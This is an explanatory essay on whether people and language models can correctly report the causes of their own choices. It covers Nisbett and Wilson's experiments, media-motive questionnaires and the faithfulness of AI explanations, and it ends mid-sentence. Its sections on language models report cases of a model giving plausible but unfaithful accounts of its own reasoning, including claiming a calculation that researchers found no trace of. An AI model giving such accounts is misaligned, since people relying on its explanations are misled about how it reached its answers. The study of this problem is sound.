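# Whether people and AI systems can accurately report the causes of their own behaviour

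## What it means to report the cause of a choice correctly

A causal self-report is a statement by a person or a language model about what caused its own choice, judgement or answer. People make such statements constantly. For example, a woman picks a thriller on a streaming service, and when her flatmate asks why, she says the plot sounded good. Much of the research on why people watch, read and listen relies on replies like hers.

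Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer correctly but give a wrong account of how they reached the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model. When asked how it added 36 and 59 to get 95, the model described the method taught in school, carrying the 1. Anthropic's researchers traced the computation inside the model and found that one path roughly estimated the total, another worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95.

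Nobody has traced the woman's film choice in that way, so her answer is harder to check. Her self-report, like Claude's, is accurate if it matches the cause that an independent test reveals. Disagreements about accuracy are often disagreements about which tests count or what the speaker was claiming.

### Cause, justification, result and process

When she says she chose the thriller because "the plot sounded good", she may be naming a cause, in which case she would have picked another film if the synopsis had been duller. She may also be giving a justification, a consideration that makes the choice sensible whether or not it influenced her. Suppose she would have taken any film at the top of the screen, and the thriller happened to be there. The good plot would still justify her choice, even though it didn't cause it.

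Philosophers draw a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which a well-informed and impartial judge would see as favouring an action, from motivating reasons, which the person acting sees as favouring it and is guided by. A motivating reason is closer to a cause, but it leaves out much of what an experimenter would count as a cause. In *Verbal Reports and "Real" Reasons*, Sandis accuses psychologists of conflating motivating reasons with causes. He argues that people often state correctly the considerations they acted on while remaining largely unaware of why those considerations struck them as reasons. The viewer may be right that she chose the film for its plot, yet not know that a poster on her way home made that sort of plot appealing. This is a good objection to any study that marks a report as false merely because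 it omits an influence. It is much weaker when the researcher asks about the influence directly and the person denies it.

The result of a mental process is also distinct from the process itself. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), the paper that made the classic case that people guess at the causes of their behaviour, uses an example from the psychologist George Miller. When people are asked for their mother's maiden name, it comes to mind at once. When they are asked how they came up with it, they can usually say only that it just came. The name is the result, and retrieving it is the process. An acquaintance of Nisbett and Wilson insisted that he did know the process, because he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was also his mother's maiden name. But the uncle's name was an intermediate result, and how it came to mind was still unexplained.

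Few people dispute that we know many of the results of our own mental processes. Even Nisbett and Wilson grant that a person knows what she is attending to and what she currently feels, and that she knows her evaluations and plans better than an observer does. So the viewer can say with some authority that the thriller appealed to her. Her authority is in doubt when she explains how the plot, cast and running time combined to make it appealing, which is a question about process.

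Claude's answer about addition shows all four. "95" is the result. The two parallel paths are the process, and they caused the answer. Claude's description of carrying the 1 is a good justification, because it shows why 95 is correct, but it is a false account of the process.

### How a report can come out right

Introspection is learning about one's own mental or internal processes in a way that outside observers cannot. It is one of at least three possible explanations for an accurate report.

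A person may explain a choice by applying a causal theory, a general belief about what usually makes people act. Nisbett and Wilson imagine a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may simply have asked himself why people enjoy parties, found the obvious answer, and checked that the people he most disliked were not there. His report is still accurate if he did enjoy the party because of the people. Such theories come from various sources, including explicit rules (one stops because the traffic light changed) and patterns that a person has noticed in her own moods. On Nisbett and Wilson's account, reports usually go wrong because someone applies a sound theory to a case it does not fit.

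People can also infer the causes of their choices by watching their own behaviour. A viewer who has picked eleven thrillers this month can conclude that she likes suspense, and her flatmate could conclude this from the same evidence. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, compare this to noticing yourself humming and inferring that a tune is playing in your head, rather than hearing the tune.

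All three routes can produce the same true report, so accuracy alone does not show that someone introspected. Showing that requires evidence of privileged access, meaning information about one's own processes that an observer with the same outside evidence lacks. In the philosophical literature, *Confabulation and rational obligations for self knowledge* (2018) describes privileged access as a way of knowing one's own mind that is both distinctive and more reliable than other people's ways of knowing it. A sincere but false account of one's own reasons is a confabulation. By that definition, whether the party guest confabulates depends on whether his theory happens to be true, even though he does the same thing either way.

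### Four ways of testing a report

The most direct test is to change a factor and then ask people how much it affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson describe one such experiment, which Nisbett ran with N. Bellows. Women read the file of an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters independently varied five things from reader to reader: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it gave her superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, and then reported how much each factor had influenced each rating. The experimenters could compare these reports with each factor's real effect, which is the average rating with the factor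 present minus the average with it absent.

Controlled experiments give strong evidence about causes but weaker evidence about individuals, because they measure the average effect on a group. If the coffee lowered the average rating a little, a reader who denies that it affected her may still be right. Language models largely avoid this problem because an experimenter can ask the same model the same question with and without the factor, starting afresh each time, which is impossible with a person.

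Researchers can check an individual's report by estimating attribute weights from many of that person's choices. An attribute weight is how much one feature of the options counts in a choice. Morris and colleagues had each participant choose 100 times between two homes or two films that differed on nine attributes, then report how much each attribute had counted. The researchers fitted mathematical models of choice to each person's decisions and compared the fitted weights with the reported ones. Their studies found people more accurate about such choices than experts expected. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) use a similar method with language models in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They train a model to choose on behalf of invented characters, estimate the weights from its choices by logistic regression (a standard way of fitting weights to either-or outcomes), and compare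 them with the weights the model states.

This test is reliable only if the fitted model matches how the person chooses. Some people consider only one attribute, and others give equal weight to every attribute they care about. An analyst who assumes that everyone weighs each attribute separately will misread these people's choices and may then wrongly conclude that their reports are inaccurate. Morris and colleagues criticise studies from the 1970s and 1980s for this, so they fit models of these common shortcuts as well as full weighing.

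An observer comparison tests whether people describe the causes of their own behaviour better than an informed outsider does. Nisbett and Wilson wanted to define awareness so that a report counts as evidence of it only if the report is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation. An observer who reads only a summary can rely only on shared theories about what causes behaviour. The observers in the study by Morris and colleagues saw every choice their partner had made, so they could also infer the partner's preferences from those choices, just as a person can infer her own preferences from her conduct. They also earned a bonus for accuracy. Outperforming these observers is therefore harder, and is stronger evidence of awareness.

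Researchers can also measure or alter the process itself. This is difficult in people because electrical or magnetic stimulation reaches whole patches of brain tissue. In language models, researchers can inspect the whole computation, though much of it is hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, and found that it formed an internal representation of Texas before answering "Austin". When they replaced this with the representation of California, the answer became "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the representation of Texas helped cause the original answer, and it does not depend on anything the model writes about itself.

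### A worked example

Suppose a viewer repeatedly chooses between two films. Each film has a score from 0 to 1 on plot, cast, length and awards. A high score for length means the running time is close to the one she likes. An analyst assumes that she multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results, and tends to choose the film with the higher total. The weights that best reproduce her choices are 0.6 for plot, 0.3 for cast, 0.1 for length and 0 for awards, so awards make no difference to her. She reports weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, in the same order. An observer who has seen all her choices guesses 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2.

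The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. The four weights in each list add up to 1, so their average is 0.25, and the calculation starts by subtracting that average from each weight.

| Attribute | Revealed weight (minus 0.25) | Viewer's report (minus 0.25) | Observer's guess (minus 0.25) |
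|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | 0.6 (0.35) | 0.5 (0.25) | 0.4 (0.15) |
| Cast | 0.3 (0.05) | 0.2 (−0.05) | 0.1 (−0.15) |
| Length | 0.1 (−0.15) | 0.1 (−0.15) | 0.3 (0.05) |
| Awards | 0 (−0.25) | 0.2 (−0.05) | 0.2 (−0.05) |
| Sum of squared distances | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

For the viewer, multiply the revealed distance by the reported distance in each row and add the products: 0.0875 − 0.0025 + 0.0225 + 0.0125 = 0.12. Then divide by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together:

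0.12 / √(0.21 × 0.09) ≈ 0.87

For the observer the products are 0.0525 − 0.0075 − 0.0075 + 0.0125 = 0.05, and

0.05 / √(0.21 × 0.05) ≈ 0.49

The viewer did better than the observer on correlation and also on a cruder measure, average error. Her numbers differ from the revealed weights by 0.1 on average, and the observer's by 0.2. Both measures are useful because a correlation ignores how spread out the numbers are. A report of 0.39, 0.27, 0.19 and 0.15 would correlate perfectly with the revealed weights while giving awards a weight they do not have.

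Even a correlation of 0.87 leaves room for real mistakes. Suppose film A scores 0.8 on plot, 0.4 on cast, 0.5 on length and 0.2 on awards, and film B scores 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 1 on the same attributes. Her revealed weights give A a total of 0.65 and B 0.59, so she will tend to pick A. The weights she reported give A 0.57 and B 0.66, so anyone who relied on her report would expect her to pick B. The whole error comes from the weight of 0.2 she reported for awards.

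She described her weights more accurately (0.87) than this observer could from her choices (0.49). This is evidence against her having merely inferred them from her choices, as the observer did. It does not prove introspection, because she may have used knowledge the observer lacked, such as memories of films she walked out of or a long-held belief that she cannot bear a weak plot. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the same could be true of their participants. They think this unlikely, partly because observers similar to the decider in age and background did no better than other observers, but they do not claim to have ruled it out.

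A single pair is weak evidence. With only four attributes, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant by the conventional test, and this observer may have been lazy or unlucky. The gap is informative when it appears on average across many viewers and observers.

If the observer had also scored 0.87, the viewer's accuracy would give no evidence that she had introspected. She might still have done so, since two people can reach the same numbers by different routes. However, both put awards at 0.2 when the choices implied 0, and this shared mistake suggests that both may have relied on the common belief that prizes sway people.

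### How a language model writes an answer and explains it

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in a text and gives a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. A program picks one of the likely options, adds it to the text, and runs the function again on the longer text, repeating these steps to produce answers of any length.

Training sets the billions of numbers stored in the function. Developers run the model over enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjust the numbers so that the word that came next in the text gets a higher probability. Engineers also call these numbers weights, but they are unrelated to attribute weights. The model develops a method for addition during training, and its developers neither write that method nor know beforehand what it will be. Fine-tuning changes the numbers again by training an existing model further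 on chosen examples.

Internal activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a particular text to produce the next word. They change with every word, while the stored numbers stay the same. The representation of Texas in the Dallas example was a pattern of activations. When researchers talk about reading or altering a model's internal state, they usually mean its activations.

Many models now write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. Each new word depends on the text so far, including the chain of thought, so the chain of thought can shape the answer, but it does not have to. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a problem that required the square root of 0.64. Claude wrote out its steps, and the researchers found activations that matched the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When the problem required the cosine of a large number,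 Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. Claude may still have done the calculation, because Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation.

A post-hoc explanation, like the description with the carried 1, comes after the answer. The model produces it through the same loop, with the question and its own answer now part of the text. Activations from the earlier words can still feed into the explanation, but nothing in the procedure makes the explanation depend on the activations that produced the answer. Anthropic suggests that the mismatch in the addition case arises because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic by itself. If that is right, the explanation resembles a report from a causal theory about how people add.

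### Faithfulness, plausibility and grounding

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) take up two terms from earlier work, plausibility and faithfulness, and say that researchers often confuse them. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that led to the model's output. The description with the carried 1 is plausible, since it would satisfy almost any reader, but it is not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations of this kind. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

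Human approval cannot show whether an explanation is faithful because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to judge that would not need the explanation. An explanation's usefulness cannot show it either. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers that came with better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached any answer.

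Developers commonly fine-tune models on human ratings of their answers, and people rate what they can see. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that this training could favour plausible explanations over faithful ones. This is a conjecture about incentives, and the passage does not measure the effect.

Measuring faithfulness is hard because no one can simply look up a model's reasoning, so researchers use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary from task to task and model to model. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that tests which look only at a model's outputs measure whether those outputs agree with one another, which it calls self-consistency. The addition case supports this argument.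 Carrying the 1 and combining two parallel paths both give 95, so comparing answers could not distinguish the two methods on sums that Claude gets right, and researchers had to examine the model's internals. Output tests can still expose a faulty explanation, such as one that names a factor as decisive when removing that factor changes nothing.

Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of what happened, and a determined critic will always find a case where it fails. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

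"Faithful" has other uses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that some researchers call an output faithful when it sticks to what the user supplied, which is a separate matter. Atkinson and colleagues use "faithfulness" for the correlation between the weights in a model's choices and the weights it reports, as in the film example. In their sense, a faithful report is an accurate one, however the model produced it.

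A self-report is grounded if it arises from the same internal state that produced the behaviour. Atkinson and colleagues reserve "introspection" for reports that are both accurate and grounded, and they call a model whose reports are accurate but not grounded a correct confabulator. Suppose a model chooses films with the viewer's weights and correctly reports them as 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, but takes those figures from a separately learned association about what viewers of this sort tend to like. Comparing its reports with its current choices would not show that they are ungrounded, but an experimenter could detect this by altering the internal state so that plot counts for less. The choices would then depend more on cast and length, and a grounded report would change to match, while the correct confabulator would still report 0.6 for plot.

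## The case that people can say why they use media

Uses-and-gratifications researchers study how people use media, whereas most earlier researchers studied how media affect people. A gratification is a satisfaction that a person seeks or gets from using a medium, such as company, relaxation or news. These researchers usually learn about gratifications by asking people.

### From radio serials to a research programme

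The psychologist Herta Herzog, in *On Borrowed Experience* (1941), interviewed 100 women in Greater New York who regularly listened to daytime serials, fifteen-minute radio dramas about everyday middle-class life. The women followed 6.6 serials on average, and one maid followed 22. Herzog conducted the first twenty interviews as open conversations and used them to develop a questionnaire.

She identified three gratifications. Some women listened for emotional release. One, who was newly married and unhappy living with her in-laws, said she could cry with the programmes. Others used the stories to make their own lives feel fuller. One woman whose husband had fallen ill loved the comic episodes of *Vic and Sade* because the couple no longer had much fun themselves. A third group took advice from the serials on coping with trouble at home.

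Herzog often disbelieved the reasons the women gave. A religious listener said she tuned in to learn to be more helpful, but her favourite episode was one in which a happy heroine's husband was murdered. Herzog concluded that she enjoyed other people's misfortunes. A few better-educated women said they had no personal interest in the stories and only wanted to see how they ended. Herzog decided that guessing the endings correctly made up for a lack of success elsewhere in their lives. These interpretations are shrewd, but she had no independent test of them, and the women could fairly have replied that she was applying a causal theory of her own.

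She did have a check on what the women said about their feelings. Half of them said a story had made them very excited, and interviewers who sat through a broadcast with some of the women saw listeners talking back to the radio and warning the heroes. This supports what they said, but it doesn't show that they listened for the excitement.

Other researchers compiled similar lists for other media. Alan Rubin reviews them in a chapter of Dominick and Fletcher's *Broadcasting Research Methods* (1985). When a delivery strike kept newspapers from New Yorkers in 1945, Berelson studied what newspapers gave their readers. He found that people used them to follow public affairs, get practical details such as film listings, escape from their problems, gain social prestige, and feel in contact with other people. He also noted that reading the paper had become a ritual that filled time. Klapper (1963)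 welcomed such lists only as first steps, since a list of uses does not by itself explain what an activity does for a person or a society.

In the early 1970s Elihu Katz and his colleagues tried to supply the missing theory. Katz, Gurevitch and Haas (1973) listed 35 needs that media might serve and sorted them into five groups, including needs for knowledge, for emotional experience and for release from tension. Katz, Blumler and Gurevitch then proposed a causal chain in the opening chapter of Blumler and Katz's *The Uses of mass communications* (1974), in which people's social and psychological circumstances create needs, the needs lead them to expect certain things of media, and those expectations shape what they watch or read. The result is gratification, along with other consequences, perhaps mostly unintended.

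### Reporting a motive and recognising one

Montgomery College's *Uses and Gratifications Theory* reprints the five assumptions behind this research. One is that people know themselves well enough to state their interests and motives in particular cases, "or at least to recognize them" when a researcher puts them into clear and familiar words. The other four are that audiences are active and much of their media use is directed at goals; that the audience member, rather than the medium, connects a need with a choice; that media compete with other ways of meeting the same need, such as seeing friends; and that researchers should put off judging the cultural worth of a programme while they study why people watch it.

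That last clause makes a weaker claim. Anyone who can name a motive unprompted should also be able to pick it out of a list, but the reverse does not hold. A person who cannot recall a former neighbour's surname may recognise it at once when she hears it. If motives work like this, researchers can use a questionnaire to find some that they would miss in an interview, especially among children.

The weaker claim is also harder to test. Psychologists who study recognition memory mix in names that were never on the original list and count how often people say they recognise them. Researchers who use motive questionnaires cannot do this, because nobody knows beforehand which reasons are false for a particular viewer. A child who agrees that she watches television because it relaxes her may have recognised her own motive, or she may just have thought it sounded like a sensible reason.

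Katz and his colleagues claimed that people can report their interests and goals, not that they can describe how a choice happens in their heads. These interests and goals are close to the evaluations and plans that even Nisbett and Wilson accept people can know. But the theory also uses the reported goals to explain what people watch. A viewer could be right that she hoped to relax and still be wrong that this hope made her turn on the television.

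### How a motive scale is made

Greenberg's study of British children, published in 1974, became the model for later scales measuring why people watch television. Children and adolescents first wrote essays about why they watched. Greenberg turned the main reasons into 31 statements, and 726 pupils aged nine, twelve and fifteen in a London school district marked how closely each statement matched their own reasons.

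He then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups statements whose scores tend to rise and fall together across people. Suppose children who agree that television relaxes them also tend to agree that it is a pleasant rest, but neither answer helps predict whether they say they watch to learn. The analysis will put the two statements about rest in one group, or factor, and the statements about learning in another. The researcher names each factor after reading the statements in it. Greenberg's factors included learning, habit, arousal, companionship, relaxation, forgetting and passing time.

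Rubin repeated part of the study in Illinois. In a pilot, younger children found 31 statements tedious, so he kept the three most closely tied to each of Greenberg's eight original factors, which left 24. He gave them to 401 pupils aged nine, thirteen and seventeen. Each pupil marked every statement as "a lot" (scored 4), "a little" (3), "not much" (2) or "not at all" (1) like their own reasons. Rubin dropped two statements that did not fit any factor well, and the rest formed six factors instead of eight. He later used a 27-statement version, which takes about five minutes to complete.

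A scale also needs to be reliable, meaning that the statements meant to measure one motive should agree with one another. Greenberg reported correlations between statements of 0.29 to 0.44 for his eight motives. If these are averages, they can be turned into a standard reliability score, where *n* is the number of statements and *r* is their average correlation:

reliability = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

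The 31 statements covered eight motives, or about four statements per motive. With an average correlation of 0.29 between statements, a four-statement scale has a reliability of 1.16 / 1.87 ≈ 0.62. With an average correlation of 0.44, its reliability is 1.76 / 2.32 ≈ 0.76. Researchers often want at least 0.7, so these scales range from slightly weak to acceptable. Even perfect reliability would not show that the reports were accurate, because a child with a mistaken view of her own motives could apply it consistently to all four statements.

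Rubin's pupils also reported how much television they watched, which programmes they preferred and how realistic they thought television was. He compared these answers with their motives using partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related after allowing for other factors, such as age.

In later research, Rubin distinguished two types of television viewer. Ritualised viewers thought highly of television, watched it often and mainly wanted diversion. Instrumental viewers thought less of it, watched less and mainly wanted information. Someone who leaves the set on all evening for something to do is close to the first type, and someone who turns it on only for an election result is close to the second.

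The ritualised type fits awkwardly with the assumption that media use is directed at goals. One statement on Rubin's questionnaire reads "Because it's a habit". In the strict sense, a habit is a learned link by which a situation sets off an action without a fresh decision. A child who turns on the television after school out of habit need not be seeking anything. Yet Rubin treated habit as a motive and scored it in the same way as learning and companionship. A child who says she watches out of habit is also describing the process behind her behaviour, rather than an aim such as learning. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people could report such processes with any authority.

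### Putting numbers on what people seek

Motive scales identify what people say they want from a medium, but they don't explain why someone would look to television for it. Philip Palmgreen and J. D. Rayburn borrowed an answer from expectancy-value theory, a general psychological theory of attitudes. On their account, the strength with which a person seeks a gratification depends on how likely she thinks the medium is to provide something, and on how good or bad she thinks that thing is:

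gratification sought = belief × evaluation

The sum of the products measures how strongly a medium or programme attracts someone. Suppose a viewer is choosing between the evening news and a comedy. She rates each belief from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly), and each evaluation from −3 (very bad) to +3 (very good).

| Attribute | Evaluation | Belief about news | News product | Belief about comedy | Comedy product |
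|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps her up to date | +3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Relaxes her | +2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Gives her something to talk about | +1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Upsets her | −2 | 0.7 | −1.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Total | | | 2.3 | | 2.4 |

The two programmes have almost the same score. After a bad day at work she might value relaxation at +3 instead of +2. The news then scores 2.5 and the comedy 3.3, so the model predicts that she will choose the comedy, although her beliefs about both programmes have not changed.

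AURA Lab's *Expectancy value theory* says that Palmgreen and Rayburn tested the model in 1982 and found that products of this kind predicted the gratifications people sought, which in turn predicted how much they used the medium. It also reports a common criticism that people may never calculate such a sum, in which case the formula only describes their attitudes after the fact. The viewer also supplies the numbers herself, rather than having them inferred from her choices as in the film example, so if she misjudges how much she values being up to date, the prediction will include her mistake.

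A person may also get something different from what she seeks. The viewer in the example might turn on the news to keep up with events and find that it is mostly sport and weather. If her belief that the news keeps her up to date then falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the product of that belief and its evaluation falls from 2.7 to 1.5, and the total for the news, with her original evaluations, falls from 2.3 to 1.1. The news now attracts her less, although she values being informed as much as before.

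Researchers distinguished what people seek from media from what they obtain in order to answer an objection that the theory is circular. A researcher might observe that people get information from the news and conclude that they watch it because they need information. The same argument would work for any programme, since people get something from almost everything they watch, so no pattern of viewing could count against the theory. If researchers ask about the two separately, the answers can differ, and the theory can predict that a viewer who gets less than she wanted will look elsewhere.

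Palmgreen, Wenner and Rayburn (1980) tried this with viewers of popular television news programmes. According to Montgomery College, each gratification sought correlated moderately or strongly with the matching gratification obtained, but viewers did not always get what they said they were looking for. The student thesis *Hot Gratifications Sought vs. Cold Expectancy Value Judgments* agrees that distinguishing gratifications sought from gratifications obtained removes the circularity in theory. It also cites Hendriks Vettehen's argument that researchers have not shown that they can separate motives from related concepts in their data. Someone who has watched the news for years may answer a question about what she seeks by remembering what she usually gets. Her answers about what she seeks and what she gets will then correlate because both describe what she gets.

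### What the defence can claim

Defenders of these reports can point first to how often similar motives recur. Children in London and Illinois gave many of the same ones, and most studies of why people use the internet look for some or all of relaxation, companionship, habit, passing time, entertainment, social interaction, information, arousal and escape. Researchers can also use the scales to detect motives specific to a new medium. In 2017 a study of people who played the mobile game *Pokémon Go* found that physical activity and nostalgia mattered alongside enjoyment. If people were inventing their reasons at random, this consistency would not appear. But some of the consistency is built in, because Rubin took his statements from Greenberg.

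Reported motives are also associated with differences in behaviour. Viewers who want information behave differently from those who want to pass the time, and researchers have linked people's stated motives for watching the news with how actively they watch it. McQuail, however, thought the approach had produced few successful predictions or causal explanations, because much media use depends on circumstances and involves only weak motives. In his view, it worked best for particular kinds of content, where people are more likely to have a definite motive.

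The defence is strongest on people's purposes, which are hard to discover without asking. A record of someone's viewing might show that she watched the news at six o'clock, but not whether she wanted to follow an election or wanted company. Women in Herzog's interviews liked the same serial about a young doctor for quite different reasons, which a record of their listening would not have shown. A sick listener wondered whether the doctor could cure her too, and another, who remembered a sad childhood, admired his care for an orphan.

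### Two objections

Daniel Chandler of Aberystwyth University observed in 1994 that viewers may repeat reasons they have heard from other people. Rubin's questionnaire made this especially easy because it began, "Here are some reasons that other people gave us for watching TV." A pupil who had no idea why he watched could still use his general beliefs about television to answer every question.

Such answers could produce the familiar factors. Factor analysis needs answers to differ between pupils, and they can differ even when pupils share the same causal theories, because pupils may apply different theories to themselves. A girl who thinks of herself as curious might agree strongly with every statement about learning, while a boy whose parents call him lazy might agree with every statement about rest. Across several hundred pupils, this would produce a learning factor and a relaxation factor,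 whether or not curiosity or tiredness had ever made anyone turn on a television. The wording alone would encourage such groupings, because statements like "it relaxes me" and "it's a pleasant rest" mean nearly the same thing.

Stable factors show that people understand and organise reasons in similar ways, but they are poor evidence that the reasons caused anyone's viewing. Greenberg and Rubin asked only the viewers. Asking friends to complete the scale on a viewer's behalf would help, because researchers could then see whose answers better predicted what the viewer went on to watch.

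The links with viewing could support the scales, but the amount of viewing was usually self-reported too. Rubin's pupils reported their motives and their viewing on the same questionnaire. Suppose that how strongly pupils think of themselves as television addicts correlates at 0.5 with their habit scores and at 0.5 with the hours they report. Even if nothing else connects the two answers, they will correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A researcher could easily mistake that for evidence that habit makes people watch more. People may also misremember how much they watched, and comparisons of self-reports with logged use have found such errors.

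Self-image less easily explains why a wish for information should go with watching the news in particular. A pupil who exaggerates everything will raise all of his scores, so the critic has to suppose that some people see themselves specifically as followers of the news, and that this shapes both their stated motives and their reported viewing. That is possible, and a questionnaire alone cannot rule it out.

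A better test follows from the theory's assumption that media compete with other ways of meeting a need. If a man watches television for company, he should watch less on evenings when friends visit. If he watches for news, their visit should make less difference, but a good radio news summary at breakfast should reduce his evening viewing. Researchers could record his reasons first and then log his viewing as his circumstances changed. They would still need to ask him about his purposes, but they could use the log to check whether those purposes affected his viewing.

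## The case that people guess at the causes of their behaviour

A questionnaire about why people watch television is useful only if viewers can state, or at least recognise, their motives. In 1977 Nisbett and Wilson argued that people usually explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly have caused it. In the experiments they cite, people overlooked things that had influenced them and named things that had not. Outsiders who only read about a situation also explained it in much the same way as the people who were in it. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups draw on the same causal theories, and that people do so even when their explanations are right.

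If people guess at the causes of their behaviour, a viewer who says she watches the news to keep up with politics may well be right, but her neighbour could often have given a researcher the same answer.

### Influences that people miss

In a study disguised as a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it. The researchers had found the effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the clothes.

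In another of their studies, 81 male students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". Students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the frequency of the target answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

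When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said that the pairs had probably affected their answers. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that these students were really aware of the effect. To check, they divided the number of students who reported an influence by the number whom the pair had actually influenced. For example, if ten of 50 students who learned "ocean-moon" say "Tide", compared with five of 50 who never saw the pair, then the pair accounts for about five answers. If ten students say it influenced them, the ratio is 200%. The actual ratios ran from 0 to 244%, so for some words nobody reported an influence, and for others more students reported one than the pair could have affected.

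The same arithmetic means that some of the students' explanations could be correct. In this example, five of the ten who said "Tide" would have said it anyway, perhaps because their mothers used it. For the other five, the word pair and their mothers' use of Tide may both have been necessary. Nisbett and Wilson concede that their participants may often have been right that something else mattered more.

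In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. If they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging as he walked past. They typically tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it within 45 seconds of this hint. Fewer than a third reported the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some participants had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that he had found to be useless. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and that the swinging cord had not.

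Bibb Latané and John Darley found something similar when they studied whether people help strangers in distress. The more bystanders there were, the less likely any one of them was to help, but participants repeatedly denied that the others had affected them. This evidence is weaker than Maier's, because people may be reluctant to admit they left someone in trouble for such a trivial reason. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge this problem and say they designed most of their own studies to give people little reason to protect their self-image.

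### Influences that people wrongly name

In one study, 90 students watched a short documentary about poor Jewish people in large cities. Some heard a power saw in the corridor, some saw a badly focused picture, and the rest watched without distraction. All rated how interesting the film was, how much it would affect other people and how sympathetic they found the main character. The experimenter then apologised to the first two groups and asked whether the noise or the poor focus had changed their ratings.

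Of the students who heard the saw, 55% said that it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Nisbett and Wilson found no such effect, and these students' ratings were, if anything, very slightly higher. The students with the blurred picture reported more accurately, and only 27% said that it had lowered a rating. Nisbett and Wilson call this the only reasonably accurate set of reports in their studies.

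The study had only 90 students. If they were split evenly, a comparison of two groups would miss a moderate effect, half a standard deviation, about half the time. The apology also gave students a cue to say that the noise had mattered. John Adair and Barry Spinner develop this criticism in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), arguing that the evidence does not hold up once demand characteristics are considered. These are cues that tell participants what answer the experimenter expects. Nisbett and Wilson had accepted that such cues might have contributed to their results with factors that had no effect.

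Their study of fiction is harder to explain in this way. They gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown in the bath. Some read the scene without a description of the baby's messy crib, some without a description of the baby, and some without either. Removing a passage changed the average emotional impact by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who had read about the crib said the passage had increased the impact. Students who had read the scene without a passage were then shown it, and they predicted the same effects that the others had wrongly reported. What students thought the experimenter wanted could still have influenced both groups, but the common belief that vivid detail makes fiction more moving would explain the match just as well.

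People can also mistake an effect for a cause. Nisbett and Wilson filmed two interviews with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one and cold and rigid in the other. Most students who saw the warm interview found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. These features were essentially the same in both films, so the students' feelings about him must have affected how they judged them. But those who saw the cold interview said that these features had made them dislike him.

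These studies show that people can be wrong about such influences, but they don't measure how often people are wrong in daily life. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected mistakes. They add that they chose badly, because most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect and many they expected to be irrelevant had one. They also report that their own predictions of the effects were no more accurate than their participants' reports.

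### Why outsiders give the same answers

The main evidence that people rely on causal theories is the similarity between participants' answers and those of outsiders. Nisbett and Bellows measured this similarity in the experiment about the applicant for a job at a crisis centre, which they published in 1977 as *Verbal Reports About Causal Influences on Social Judgments*. The participants were women who read the applicant's file and reported on the five factors, such as the spilled coffee. Observers who never saw the file answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was physically attractive.

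Nisbett and Wilson expected the readers to be accurate about their ratings of the applicant's intelligence, because people learn clear rules about what counts as a sign of intelligence. They expected much less accuracy about the other ratings. The correlations fitted this prediction:

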